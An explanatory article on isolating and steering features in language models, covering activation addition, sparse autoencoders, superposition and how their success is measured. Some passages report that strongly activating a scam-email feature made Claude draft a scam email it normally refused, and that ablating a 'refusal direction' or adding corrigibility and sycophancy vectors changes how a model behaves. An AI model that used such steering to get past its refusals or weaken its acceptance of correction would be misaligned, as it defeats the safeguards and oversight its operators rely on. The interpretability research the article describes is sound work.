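# Isolating and steering features inside language models, and measuring whether it works

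## What it means to isolate a feature and change it

Feature steering changes what a language model writes by altering the model's internal numbers while it runs, without retraining it or rewording the prompt. Researchers look for the pattern of numbers that represents one concept, such as a landmark, the French language or an error in code. They then make that pattern stronger or weaker and compare the new output with the old. The technique comes from interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs. Researchers use it to control models and to test ideas about how models work, but they have no agreed measure of how well it does either.

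The best-known example, from May 2024, used a sparse autoencoder that Anthropic had trained on the middle layer of its language model Claude 3 Sonnet. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's internal numbers from a few active units out of a very large set. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) reported that one of the autoencoder's roughly 34 million units became active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages, and even on pictures of it. They clamped that unit, holding it at ten times the highest value it had reached on the autoencoder's training data, and the model began to identify itself as the bridge. When asked "what is your physical form?", Claude usually answered that it was an AI model and had none. With the unit amplified, it answered "I am the Golden Gate Bridge… my physical form is the iconic bridge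 itself…", according to Anthropic's announcement.

Anthropic put an altered Claude 3 Sonnet online for 24 hours. According to *Golden Gate Claude*, Anthropic's page about the demonstration, the model would advise a user who asked how to spend ten dollars to drive across the Golden Gate Bridge and pay the toll. If asked for a love story, it would write about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. Anthropic had not given the model a hidden instruction to play a bridge or trained it further on texts about bridges. Because the model was proprietary, outsiders needed a different one to study the effect. In *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, Louapre (2025) set out to reproduce it with open-source models and the Eiffel Tower.

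### Activations, features and directions

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. Nearly all current models are transformers, which pass the tokens through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers for each token, called the activation, which often contains several thousand numbers.

The residual stream is the running activation that each layer reads from and adds to. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) describes how the stream begins as a numerical encoding of the prompt's tokens, each layer adds the result of its computation, and the model decodes the final state into a prediction of the next token. A change at one layer therefore reaches all the layers after it. Information also moves only forward through the text. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) give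 the example of the word "bar" in "The bar closes at 4" and "The bar is made of metal". The model's activation at "bar" is the same in both sentences because the words that would settle its meaning come later.

An activation is a list of numbers, so it is also a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries. A direction is an arrow of length one in that space, which researchers take to stand for a feature. A feature is a property that the model represents, such as the text being in French. To find how strongly an activation h expresses a direction v, researchers compute the dot product h·v by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Every activation has a dot product with every direction, so one activation can express many features at once. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of the Matterhorn,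 where a single activation could lie far along separate directions for tallness, symmetry, pyramids and peaks.

The assumption behind all this is the linear representation hypothesis, which *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, states as the claim that high-level concepts correspond to linear directions in activation space. A formal version exists for concepts that are simply present or absent. In the form that *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) takes over from earlier work by Park and colleagues, it includes the condition

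Pr(m = 1 | ℓ + αℓ_m) > Pr(m = 1 | ℓ)

where ℓ is the model's representation of the text so far, ℓ_m is the direction for the concept m, and α is a positive amount. In words, a step along the concept's direction makes the concept more probable.

The idea that each feature corresponds to a single direction remains a working assumption. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) notes that no accepted theory explains how language models organise meaning internally, and it lists features that do not fit this idea, such as weekdays and months, which models represent as points on a circle. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, point out that such a feature can still count as linear because it occupies a plane, but no single direction captures it. When steering, a fixed arrow that moves Monday's point to Tuesday's would not move Thursday's to Friday's.

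### Three ways to change an activation

The simplest intervention is addition:

h′ = h + αv

Here v is the steering vector and α is the steering strength. A negative α pushes the activation away from the concept. If v has length one, the reading along v changes by exactly α, whatever the activation was before.

Ablation removes the concept's direction from the activation:

h′ = h − (h·v)v

The term (h·v)v is the part of the activation that lies along v, so subtracting it makes the reading zero. An activation with no component along v is unchanged.

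A toy activation of two numbers illustrates addition and ablation. Let h = (5, 0) and v = (0.6, 0.8), which has length one. The reading h·v is 3. Addition with α = 2 gives (6.2, 1.6), and the reading rises to 5. Ablation gives (3.2, −2.4), and the reading falls to 0. Both operations also change the first number, so they would alter a second concept that lay along the first axis.

The length of a steering vector affects the result when researchers add the vector, but not when they ablate its direction, because ablation first scales the vector to length one. Yao and colleagues illustrate the difference with work by Arditi and colleagues on how models refuse requests. Arditi's group added a vector at its original length in one experiment and ablated the same vector's direction in another. Both interventions worked, and the group reported both as evidence for a single refusal direction, although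 only the addition depended on the vector's length.

Clamping, the method behind the Golden Gate demonstration, needs a sparse autoencoder. Its encoder turns the activation h into a long list z of mostly zero values, one for each unit. These units are its latents (Templeton and colleagues call them features). Its decoder turns the list back into an approximate activation ĥ. Jørgensen and Hansen set out the procedure in three equations. First they record the reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the autoencoder failed to rebuild:

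e = h − ĥ(z)

Next they overwrite the chosen latent f with the value α and leave every other latent alone:

z_int = z ⊙ (1 − m) + αm

The mask m is 1 at position f and 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Finally they decode the edited list and add the error back:

h′ = ĥ(z_int) + e

The last step keeps the autoencoder's inaccuracy from affecting the experiment. For the three autoencoders that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, the reconstruction accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variance in the activations. Without the error term, the model would have run on activations missing up to 35 per cent of their variance, and that loss could have caused any change in its output.

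A little algebra shows how clamping relates to addition. The decoder is linear, so all the latents that stay the same cancel out, and the three equations reduce to

h′ = h + (α − z_f)d_f

where z_f is the latent's original value and d_f is the vector that the decoder assigns to it. Clamping is thus addition with a strength that varies from token to token. If α is 10, a token on which the latent was at 0 receives a push of 10, and a token on which it was already at 4 receives a push of 6. Clamping to zero resembles ablation, but it subtracts the amount that the encoder detected, which need not equal the dot product of the activation with d_f.

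### Steering vectors from examples

Researchers can also obtain a steering vector without an autoencoder. They collect texts that express a concept and texts that do not, record the activations at one layer, and subtract one average from the other:

v = mean of h with the concept − mean of h without it

This is the difference-in-means vector. In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) scale it to length one. They take its dot product with an activation to detect the concept, and add a multiple of it to the activation to steer the model.

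Contrastive activation addition, or CAA, builds the same kind of vector from matched pairs. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) wrote each multiple-choice question twice, once with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and once with the letter of the opposite answer. One question asks whether the model consents to a change that would make it speak in more slang. They took the activation at the answer letter in both versions, subtracted one from the other, and averaged the differences over the dataset. They then added the vector at every token position after the user's prompt. The average of the differences equals the difference of the averages. Pairing controls for whatever the two versions share, because it cancels out in the subtraction. An earlier method, activation addition, used a single pair of prompts such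 as "love" and "hate", where far more can differ by accident. *OPIUM*, a method from July 2026, still starts from a CAA vector and reads the activations at the last token of the prompt.

Taking the difference between matched examples removes only what they share. If the answer that shows the behaviour were always "A", the vector would encode the letter A as well as the behaviour. Panickssery and colleagues found that activations in their data always separated by letter, but began to separate by behaviour only about a third of the way up the layers.

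To find a vector with difference-in-means, someone must first name the concept and gather examples. An autoencoder instead supplies millions of unlabeled candidate directions, and someone must then work out what each one represents. Templeton and colleagues thought their autoencoder method was valuable mainly because it found abstractions that nobody had thought to specify.

### Four claims that need separate evidence

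People often say that in the Golden Gate demonstration, Anthropic found the bridge feature and turned it up. This combines four claims: the direction detects the concept, it is isolated from other concepts, changing it changes the model's behaviour, and the change in behaviour is due to that concept.

Researchers can test detection as a classification task, using only text. Templeton and colleagues had another Anthropic model, Claude 3 Opus, grade about a thousand activations of the bridge latent from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). Strong activations fitted the label well, but weak ones also covered other San Francisco landmarks. It was harder to measure how reliably the latent responds to mentions of the bridge, so they did only a basic check, using the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages. They also warned that such examples "do not establish causal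 links", because a latent could respond consistently to something without having any function in the model.

Isolating the bridge feature means changing it without changing other concepts. Anthropic found latents for Alcatraz, the Golden State Warriors and the Hitchcock film *Vertigo* close to the bridge latent. A latent can detect the bridge very well and still overlap with these neighbours, in which case pushing along its direction moves them too, as the first number moved in the toy example. Testing for isolation therefore requires measuring other concepts before and after the intervention. A further obstacle, noted by Wu and colleagues, is that there is no ground-truth set of features to check an autoencoder against.

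Only an intervention can show that a latent affects the model's behaviour. Templeton and colleagues found a latent that responded to bugs in Python, C and Scheme code but not to spelling mistakes in English prose, and they treated this only as evidence about what activates the latent. They then clamped it to three times its maximum activation on correct code, and the model produced an error message for a fault that did not exist. When they clamped it to minus five times the maximum on code that did contain a bug, the model gave the result that the corrected code would have returned.

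A vector built from sensible examples can still fail to change the model's behaviour as intended. Panickssery and colleagues measured the average probability that Llama 2 13B Chat, a model from 2023, gave to the answer matching each behaviour on 50 test questions. Adding the vector for corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, raised this probability from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. Adding the vector for sycophancy, which they built the same way and applied at the same layer, slightly lowered the probability of the sycophantic answer, from 0.63 to 0.60, when it should have raised it.

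Detectors and steering vectors are different mathematical objects, which is one reason to keep detection and effect apart. A detector is a list of weights w that turns an activation h into a number, w·h. A steering vector v is a displacement that researchers add to the activation. Both are lists of the same length, but Yao and colleagues show that they respond differently to a change of coordinates. If an invertible matrix A maps every activation h to Ah, the steering vector becomes Av, while the detector must become A⁻ᵀw (the inverse transpose of A times w) to give the same readings. Researchers must therefore choose a geometry, a rule for lengths and angles, before they can identify one with the other. *Beyond the Black Box* reviews formal work that proposes one such rule, a "causal inner product" that links detection to steering. A sparse autoencoder keeps the two roles separate, with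 an encoder that detects the feature and a decoder that supplies the vector that clamping adds.

A striking demonstration can easily seem to prove that the named concept caused the change in behaviour, even when other explanations remain. Anthropic concluded from its experiments that the features "causally shape the model's behavior". The outputs do show that changing the latents changed the behaviour. The bridge example is also evidence that the concept mattered, because a random disturbance is very unlikely to make a model talk about one particular bridge. The scam email example in the same announcement is less clear. Claude normally refused to write a scam email, but it drafted one when Anthropic strongly activated a latent that responds to scam emails. The concept of a scam email may have produced the draft, but a large enough push in any of many directions might also have stopped the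 model from refusing. The announcement describes no comparison that would distinguish these explanations, such as a push of the same size along an unrelated direction to see whether the model still refuses.

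## Why features overlap inside a model

A feature sometimes corresponds to a single neuron, which is one entry of an activation at a layer where the network applies a non-linear function to each entry separately. Such a neuron responds to one recognisable thing, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things and are called polysemantic. Neurons that respond to only one thing seem to be rare in large language models, according to Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) in *Toy Models of Superposition*. They attribute this to superposition, in which a model stores more features than it has dimensions, so the directions of those features cannot all be at right angles.

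Superposition is only one possible cause of polysemantic neurons, according to *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022). Suppose a layer has two neurons, with one feature along (0.71, 0.71) and another along (0.71, −0.71). Both neurons respond to both features, but the two directions are at right angles, so a push along one doesn't change the reading along the other. Polysemantic neurons alone are therefore no obstacle to steering along directions, though superposition is.

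Whether a neuron counts as polysemantic also depends on who is describing it. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, treat the set of inputs that activate a neuron as a single concept, even though people may have no word for it.

### A network that learns to overlap

Nobody has a list of the features in a real language model, so Elhage and colleagues built networks so small that they could choose the features themselves. The input x is a list of n invented features. Each feature is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses this list into a smaller number of dimensions and then tries to rebuild it:

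h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of the matrix W is the network's direction for feature i. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and b is a list of learned offsets. Training penalises the squared error on each feature, weighted by the feature's importance.

With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the network stored depended on how sparse they were. When the features were almost always present, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. At 80 per cent sparsity it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent it stored all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon.

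Sparsity lets a network store two features in one dimension with few errors. The network can represent the first feature as +1 and the second as −1, so that h = x₁ − x₂. If x₁ is 0.8 and x₂ is absent, h is 0.8, and the outputs ReLU(0.8) = 0.8 and ReLU(−0.8) = 0 are both correct. If both features are 0.8, h is 0 and the network loses both. When the features are independent and each is absent from 90 per cent of inputs, exactly one appears on 18 per cent of inputs, and both appear together, causing errors, on only 1 per cent.

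Elhage and colleagues express this trade as two competing terms. For a network without the ReLU, the loss behaves like

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wⱼ·Wᵢ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. The first term falls as the network represents more features. The second, which they call interference, grows as the directions overlap, and in a purely linear network it always makes extra features a bad bargain. The ReLU changes the balance. When only one feature is present, it wipes out any negative interference on the others, and a slightly negative offset also removes small positive interference.

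Language appears to suit overlapping features because most tokens have nothing to do with any given person or topic. Elhage and colleagues guess that people as little known as themselves come up in fewer than one token in a million. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes this regime as having far fewer active features than neurons, and far fewer neurons than total features.

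Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced the basic toy-model results, although the Redwood group found that the conditions for superposition depend on the activation function. The evidence from full-sized networks is less direct. Elhage and colleagues relied on the match between their toy networks and the polysemantic neurons that others had observed. They expected superposition to occur in real models too, but were much less sure about the pentagons and other shapes.

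### How far one push reaches

The cost of overlap for steering follows from one line of algebra. Let v_i and v_j be directions of length one for two features. After adding αv_i to an activation h, the reading for feature j is

(h + αv_i)·v_j = h·v_j + α(v_i·v_j)

The push therefore changes feature j's reading by the steering strength α times the cosine of the angle between the two directions. In the pentagon, a push along one feature raises the readings of its two neighbours by 0.31α and lowers those of the other two by 0.81α.

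High-dimensional spaces have room for many more nearly perpendicular directions. The cosine between two random directions in 4,096 dimensions averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√4096, or about 0.016. If 16,000 other features have random directions, the largest overlap with v_i will typically be a little over 0.06. A standard tail bound, which *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) applies to random directions, implies that on average no more than one of the 16,000 overlaps will exceed about 0.07. A steering vector of length 100 along v_i then changes a typical other feature's reading by about 1.6 and the most affected one by 6 or 7.

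Whether a disturbance of 1.6 is large depends on the scale of the features. Suppose no feature in this imaginary model naturally exceeds 10. A push of 100 is then ten times the natural maximum, the same multiple Anthropic used to steer its Golden Gate Bridge feature. The typical disturbance is 16 per cent of another feature's full range, and the worst is more than 60 per cent.

The squares of the 16,000 small, unwanted changes sum to about 39,000, against 10,000 for the intended change. Elhage and colleagues use a similar sum, of squared overlaps, to measure how much a feature shares its dimension with others. A value of 1 or more means that some group of other features can activate the feature's direction as strongly as the feature itself does. Here the value is 16,000/4,096, or about 3.9.

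These figures are a baseline rather than a prediction, because features in a trained model may not be arranged at random. In the toy networks, features often ended up arranged so that each one interfered with only a few others.

The calculation also assumes that a feature's detector and its steering vector point the same way. Garg and colleagues drop this assumption and give each feature a representation vector a and a separate probe vector b to read it. The interference from feature i in the reading of feature j is then α(b_j·a_i). For example, if "cat" has a = (1, 0) and "happy" has a = (0.6, 0.8), their cosine similarity is 0.6. But if the model reads "cat" with b = (1, −0.75), adding any amount of "happy" leaves the reading unchanged, because b·a = 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. Two steering vectors can therefore have a high cosine similarity without disturbing each other's readings.

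Perfect isolation is impossible once there are more features than dimensions. It would require every probe to return 1 for its own feature and 0 for all the others. For m features, those readings form an m × m identity matrix, which has rank m. But in a layer with d dimensions, the matrix of readings can have rank at most d. If m is greater than d, some probes must therefore return nonzero readings for other features. This interference comes from the model's limited number of dimensions, so no method of finding the directions, including a better autoencoder, can remove it.

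Garg and colleagues also worked out how many features fit if small errors are acceptable. When at most k of m features are active at once, on the order of k² log m dimensions are enough for linear readout. The number of features can thus grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, but doubling the number active at once roughly quadruples the dimensions needed.

### Features that go together

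Real features are correlated, which produces much larger overlaps than chance does. When Elhage and colleagues made some toy features appear together, the network put them at right angles if it had room. With less room, it placed them close together, so activating one raised the reading of the other. With even less room, it merged two features a and b into the single direction (a + b)/√2 and discarded the difference between them, which makes it impossible to steer one without the other. Features that rarely appeared together tended to point in opposing directions, so steering towards one steers away from the other.

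A researcher's examples can add a correlation that is not in the model. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) describe a probe trained on French text that is disproportionately about men, which could learn to detect men as well as French. A difference-in-means vector would have the same problem. If 80 per cent of the French examples and 50 per cent of the English ones concern men, the vector contains the French direction plus 0.3 of the direction for men. Better-matched examples would fix this, but they would not separate features that the model itself has merged.

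Some concepts overlap because of what they mean. Park and colleagues call two concepts causally separable if each can vary while the other stays fixed. Language and gender are separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist. Switching from English to French and switching from English to Russian are not, because the same word can't make both switches. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (2025), by Park and co-authors, extends the theory to concepts with no natural opposite, such as "is an animal", and proves a relationship between the hierarchy of concepts and the geometry of their vectors. The paper tests the theory on more than 900 concepts in the Gemma and Llama 3 models. A vector for "dog" that left "animal" unchanged would be a failure, so researchers testing isolation have to decide in advance which concepts should change together.

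### Features that need more than one direction

The weekdays lie on a circle, which creates a different difficulty. If the seven days were evenly spaced, neighbours would be about 51 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.62. A push of size α towards Monday would then raise the reading for Tuesday by 0.62α, some forty times the typical overlap between random directions in 4,096 dimensions. Addition also moves points off the circle. On a circle of radius one, a push of length one towards a target day doubles the distance from the centre for a point already at the target. It moves a point on the opposite side of the circle to the centre, which represents no day. Changing the day while keeping the point on the circle requires a rotation.

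Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, study the general case. A feature manifold is a feature whose values form a curve or surface spanning several dimensions. They trained sparse autoencoders on points from a circle and found that each latent responded to its own arc. Adding latents could keep reducing the training loss until there were dozens of them. Clamping one latent would push along one arc of a larger feature, with other latents covering the arcs nearby. It remains open how often this happens in real models. When the points varied in distance from the centre as well as in angle, the autoencoders no longer divided the shape in this way.

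Many researchers do not test for such shapes. According to *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), in a substantial fraction of earlier work, researchers assume linearity to justify linear probes, sparse autoencoders and steering vectors.

### Whether the dot product measures overlap

All the cosines above use the ordinary dot product, and Park and colleagues argue that nothing in a model's training makes it the right choice. Their argument concerns the last step of the model, where a vector λ for the text so far meets a vector γ for each possible next word:

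P(word | text) ∝ exp(λ·γ)

Multiplying every γ by an invertible matrix A and every λ by the inverse transpose of A leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Training depends only on those probabilities, so it cannot select one version over the other. But the angles between directions can change. For example, the matrix that leaves (1, 0) alone and sends (0, 1) to (1, 1) turns two perpendicular directions into two with a cosine of 0.71, without affecting the text the model produces.

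Park and colleagues therefore choose the measure by its meaning. They define a causal inner product as one under which causally separable concepts are at right angles. To estimate it, they assume that a word drawn at random from the vocabulary reveals little about one such concept through the other: learning that the word is French says almost nothing about whether it refers to a man. This leads to

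⟨u, w⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ w

where Cov(γ) is the covariance of the word vectors across the vocabulary. The assumption leaves a whole family of possible products, and Park and colleagues had no principle for picking this one beyond its simplicity. Their experiments on Llama 2 gave some evidence that it follows meaning better than the ordinary product.

The theory also describes an ideal steering vector, which makes its own concept more probable without changing the probability of any causally separable concept. This vector must have a zero dot product with the word-space direction of each of those other concepts, which is possible only if their directions don't span the whole space. Changing the inner product can show that an apparent overlap was an artefact of the coordinates, but it can't increase the number of independent directions beyond the number of dimensions.

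Researchers disagree about how to read the corrected angles. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) treats two concepts as approximately separable when their causal inner product is near zero, and treats structured departures from zero as signs of a remaining association. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, reports that the right angles in both of Park's papers appear practically everywhere, even where they should not. If that is correct, a right angle under this measure is weak evidence that two concepts are separate. Yao and colleagues conclude that the linear representation hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same.

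### What later layers can filter out

A changed reading does not have to change what the model writes. In the toy networks, the ReLU and the negative offset discard small interference, and later layers of a language model could do the same. Suppose a later neuron does not respond to any reading below 2. At a steering strength of 100, the typical disturbance of 1.6 has no effect on it, while the worst one exceeds the threshold by 4 or 5. At a strength of 25, even the worst is below 2. Side effects could then be absent under weak steering and appear quite suddenly as the strength rises.

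Such a filter protects only features that are absent. If feature j already reads 5, an extra 1.6 raises it to 6.6, with none of the increase filtered out. Overlap also does little harm when features are rarely active, but steering can hold a feature active on every token, at levels that may never have occurred in training. In the toy networks, Elhage and colleagues found that small inputs designed to exploit the overlaps did more than three times as much damage once superposition had formed. The filters had been trained on ordinary inputs and gave less protection against these.

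Garg and colleagues proved that adding an offset and an activation function to a linear probe does not significantly increase the number of features a layer can hold. But classical results on compressed sensing, the recovery of sparse signals from few measurements, show that a fully non-linear decoder needs far fewer dimensions and can recover every feature exactly. If few enough features were active, a model that used such a decoder would decode a push along a_i as an increase in feature i alone, despite the overlap. Nobody has shown that language models do this. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, regard interference in the connections between features as a central obstacle to understanding a model beyond single examples. The cosine between two directions therefore gives the disturbance that enters the next layer, but not how much of it reaches the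 output.

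## How sparse autoencoders separate features, and what sparsity costs

Language models don't come with a list of their feature directions, so researchers have to infer them from activations. Sparse autoencoders do this by assuming that only a few features are active at a time, which is also what makes superposition possible. If each activation is a sum of a few vectors from one large collection, a network trained to reconstruct millions of activations, using only a few vectors for each, may learn that collection.

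### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

The encoder computes one number for each latent:

z = σ(W_enc(h − b_dec) + b_enc)

Each row of W_enc is the detector for one latent. The offsets in b_enc raise or lower the readings, and the activation function σ turns most of them into zeros. The decoder then adds up the vectors of the active latents:

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Column i of W_dec is d_i, the vector that clamping adds to steer with latent i. The constant b_dec is an offset that the encoder subtracts and the decoder puts back. Training adjusts all these numbers to lower the loss

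‖h − ĥ‖² + λS(z)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. S(z) measures how far the code z is from sparse, and λ sets the weight of this penalty.

A small example shows why the activation function matters. Suppose two latents have the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and the activation (5, 0) contains only the first feature. If the encoder uses the same directions with no offsets, the readings are 5 and 3, and the decoder returns (6.8, 2.4). The reading of 3 is interference. ReLU, the activation function of the early designs, doesn't remove it because ReLU removes only negative readings. An offset of −3 would bring the second reading to zero, but it would also lower that latent's reading by 3 whenever its feature was present. With only two latents, the encoder could learn different weights that cancel the interference, but it can't do so for every pair once latents outnumber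 dimensions.

A sparse autoencoder usually has far more latents than the activations it reconstructs have dimensions. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained one with 16 million latents on activations from OpenAI's GPT-4. Many latents in such large autoencoders can die, meaning that they stop activating during training. Only 12 million of the 34 million in Anthropic's largest autoencoder remained alive, and 90 per cent died in some of Gao's test runs. Gao's group cut the share to 7 per cent in the 16-million-latent autoencoder by initialising the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding a loss term that trains dead latents to predict the remaining reconstruction error.

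### Why L1 shrinks activations

Researchers want a low L0, the average number of latents active per token. But L0 counts whole latents, so a tiny change in the weights usually leaves it unchanged, and training by gradient descent gets no slope to follow. Early autoencoders for language models used the L1 penalty instead, which adds up the sizes of the activations:

S(z) = Σᵢ |zᵢ|

This has a slope, but it charges for strength as well as for presence. Suppose a single feature of strength a is present, and its latent has a decoder vector of length one. The loss is

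(a − z)² + λz

which is lowest at z = a − λ/2. With a = 5 and λ = 1, the latent reads 4.5, and a feature weaker than 0.5 disappears altogether. Clamping the latent to zero would then subtract 4.5 and leave a tenth of the feature in the activation.

Training can also lower the L1 penalty without making the activations sparser. For example, halving the encoder's outputs and doubling the decoder's vectors halves the penalty without changing the reconstruction or L0. Researchers prevent this by fixing the decoder vectors at length one or by weighting each activation in the penalty by the length of its decoder vector.

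Gao and colleagues tested for shrinkage in trained autoencoders. They froze the decoder and the choice of active latents, then searched for the activation values that gave the best reconstruction. In ReLU autoencoders trained with L1, these values were higher on average than the ones the encoder produced. Correcting for shrinkage closed only part of the gap in reconstruction error between these autoencoders and designs without L1.

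### Gated, TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders

Three designs from 2024 decide whether a latent is active separately from estimating its strength. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) splits the encoder into a gate, which decides which latents are on, and a second part, which sets their values. The L1 penalty applies only to the gate. An on-off gate provides no useful gradient for training either. The loss therefore has a third term, which measures the error when a frozen copy of the decoder reconstructs the activation from the gate's values before thresholding. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) gives the formula for this term. Gated autoencoders needed half as many active latents as the standard design for comparable reconstruction.

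TopK, the design that Gao and colleagues used, keeps the k largest latent activations and sets the rest to zero. The researcher chooses L0 directly, so TopK doesn't need a sparsity penalty, which would shrink the activations. In August 2026, *Thinking vs. NoThinking*, a study of reasoning in language models, adopted TopK to avoid this shrinkage. The drawback is that every token gets exactly k latents, regardless of how much there is to represent. A variant called BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of activations, so some tokens can use more latents than others.

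JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold θ. It sets readings below θ to zero and leaves those above it unchanged. In the example with readings of 5 and 3, a threshold of 3.5 on the second latent removes the false 3, while a genuine reading of 5 on that latent would stay at 5. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) trained this design with a penalty on L0 itself. For one isolated feature of strength a, switching the latent on removes an error of a² and adds a penalty of λ. This lowers the total loss when a exceeds √λ, and the best value is then the full a.

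The L0 penalty still has no slope for a single activation. But averaged over many activations, raising a threshold switches off a predictable share of latents, and the group estimated that effect from values close to the threshold. On Gemma 2 9B, a Google model from 2024, JumpReLU autoencoders reconstructed activations better than gated ones at the same L0, and as well as or slightly better than TopK ones. Five human raters found latents from all three designs about equally interpretable. However, JumpReLU and TopK autoencoders produced more latents that were active on over 10 per cent of tokens than gated ones did, and these latents tended to be harder to interpret.

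### The frontier has no correct end

Suppose that 20 active latents leave an error of 0.30 and 60 leave 0.18. With a penalty of λ for each active latent, the losses are 0.30 + 20λ and 0.18 + 60λ. The sparser code has the lower loss when 40λ exceeds 0.12, or when λ exceeds 0.003. At λ = 0.002, the denser code has a loss of 0.30 and the sparser code 0.34. At λ = 0.005, the denser code has a loss of 0.48 and the sparser code 0.40. The language model does not determine which of these values of λ is right.

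To compare designs, researchers train autoencoders of each design at different values of λ or k and plot the error against L0. This curve is called the sparsity-reconstruction frontier. One design beats another if it has less error at the same L0, but the plot doesn't show which L0 to use.

When many latents are active, low reconstruction error is weak evidence that they represent meaningful features. Any set of linearly independent vectors can reconstruct every activation exactly if there are as many vectors as dimensions, whatever the vectors represent. Gao and colleagues found that several measures of latent quality worsened at 512 active latents in GPT-2 small, whose activations have 768 dimensions.

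An autoencoder can also be too sparse. With unlimited latents and only one active at a time, it could have a separate latent for every possible activation, like a lookup table. Gao and colleagues note that it would reconstruct perfectly but contain no structure. A milder version of this problem can arise in ordinary training. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, describe how using one latent for "red triangle" is sparser than using separate latents for "red" and "triangle". They regard sparsity as only a proxy for interpretability.

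Between these extremes, raising L0 also improves some measures of quality and worsens others. When Gao and colleagues raised it, simple patterns of tokens explained the latents less well, but removing a single latent affected fewer of the model's possible next words.

### How much of the activation, and how much of the model

Explained variance compares the reconstruction error with the error from always guessing the average activation h̄:

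explained variance = 1 − mean ‖h − ĥ‖² / mean ‖h − h̄‖²

If the errors of 0.30 and 0.18 above are fractions of this baseline, the two autoencoders explain 70 and 82 per cent of the variance. Variance explained weights each part of an activation by its size, so reconstructing a large part that later layers do not use raises the score more than reconstructing a small part that determines the next word.

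Loss recovered measures the effect on the model's predictions. Researchers run the model with ĥ in place of h and record its loss on ordinary text, where a higher loss means worse predictions. They compare the result with the loss of the intact model and the loss when they set the whole activation to zero:

loss recovered = (L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L_model)

Suppose the model's loss is 2.5 nats per token when intact, 12.5 with the activation zeroed and 2.7 with the autoencoder's reconstruction. The autoencoder recovers 9.8 of the 10 nats, or 98 per cent. But the loss is still 0.2 nats higher than the intact model's, so the geometric mean of the probability assigned to the correct token has fallen by about 18 per cent. An autoencoder that raised the loss by 1 nat would still score 90 per cent.

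As Gao and colleagues pointed out, the score is high because zeroing the activation nearly destroys the model, so almost anything looks good by comparison. If a gentler baseline, such as inserting the average activation, gave a loss of 4.5, the first autoencoder would score 90 per cent instead of 98. *Jumping Ahead* mainly uses the increase in loss itself, which is 0.2 nats in this example.

Gao and colleagues also made the loss easier to interpret by converting it into pretraining compute. Their GPT-4 autoencoder recovered 98.2 per cent of the loss by the zeroing measure, but they calculated that a model could match the altered GPT-4's loss with 10 per cent of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Both figures describe one autoencoder from 2024, on a model released in 2023. The conversion also requires a curve of loss against training compute for comparable models, which few people outside the developer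 have.

When Anthropic clamped features, it added the reconstruction error back, so steering did not cause this loss. The error still limits steering, because a feature that no latent captures stays in the error term, where a researcher can't select it.

### What the error contains

Some of the error, but probably not all of it, consists of features that a larger autoencoder would find. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) splits the error into a part that a linear function of the activation can predict and a remainder that it cannot. A new autoencoder trained on the remainder had a higher reconstruction loss and less interpretable latents than one trained on the linear part. The size of the remainder was also harder to predict from the activation, which suggests that it contains fewer features that the original autoencoder missed.

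Gao and colleagues found a similar limit with a different method. They fitted a formula for how the unexplained variance in GPT-4's activations changes with the number of latents and the number active. The fit improved substantially when they included a term that does not shrink as latents are added. With their coefficients, the formula gives about 30 per cent unexplained variance for 16 million latents with 32 active, and about 20 per cent for an unlimited number of latents. The second figure extrapolates far beyond any autoencoder they trained. They suggest that part of the variance that remains however many latents are added could be unstructured noise, or structure of some other kind.

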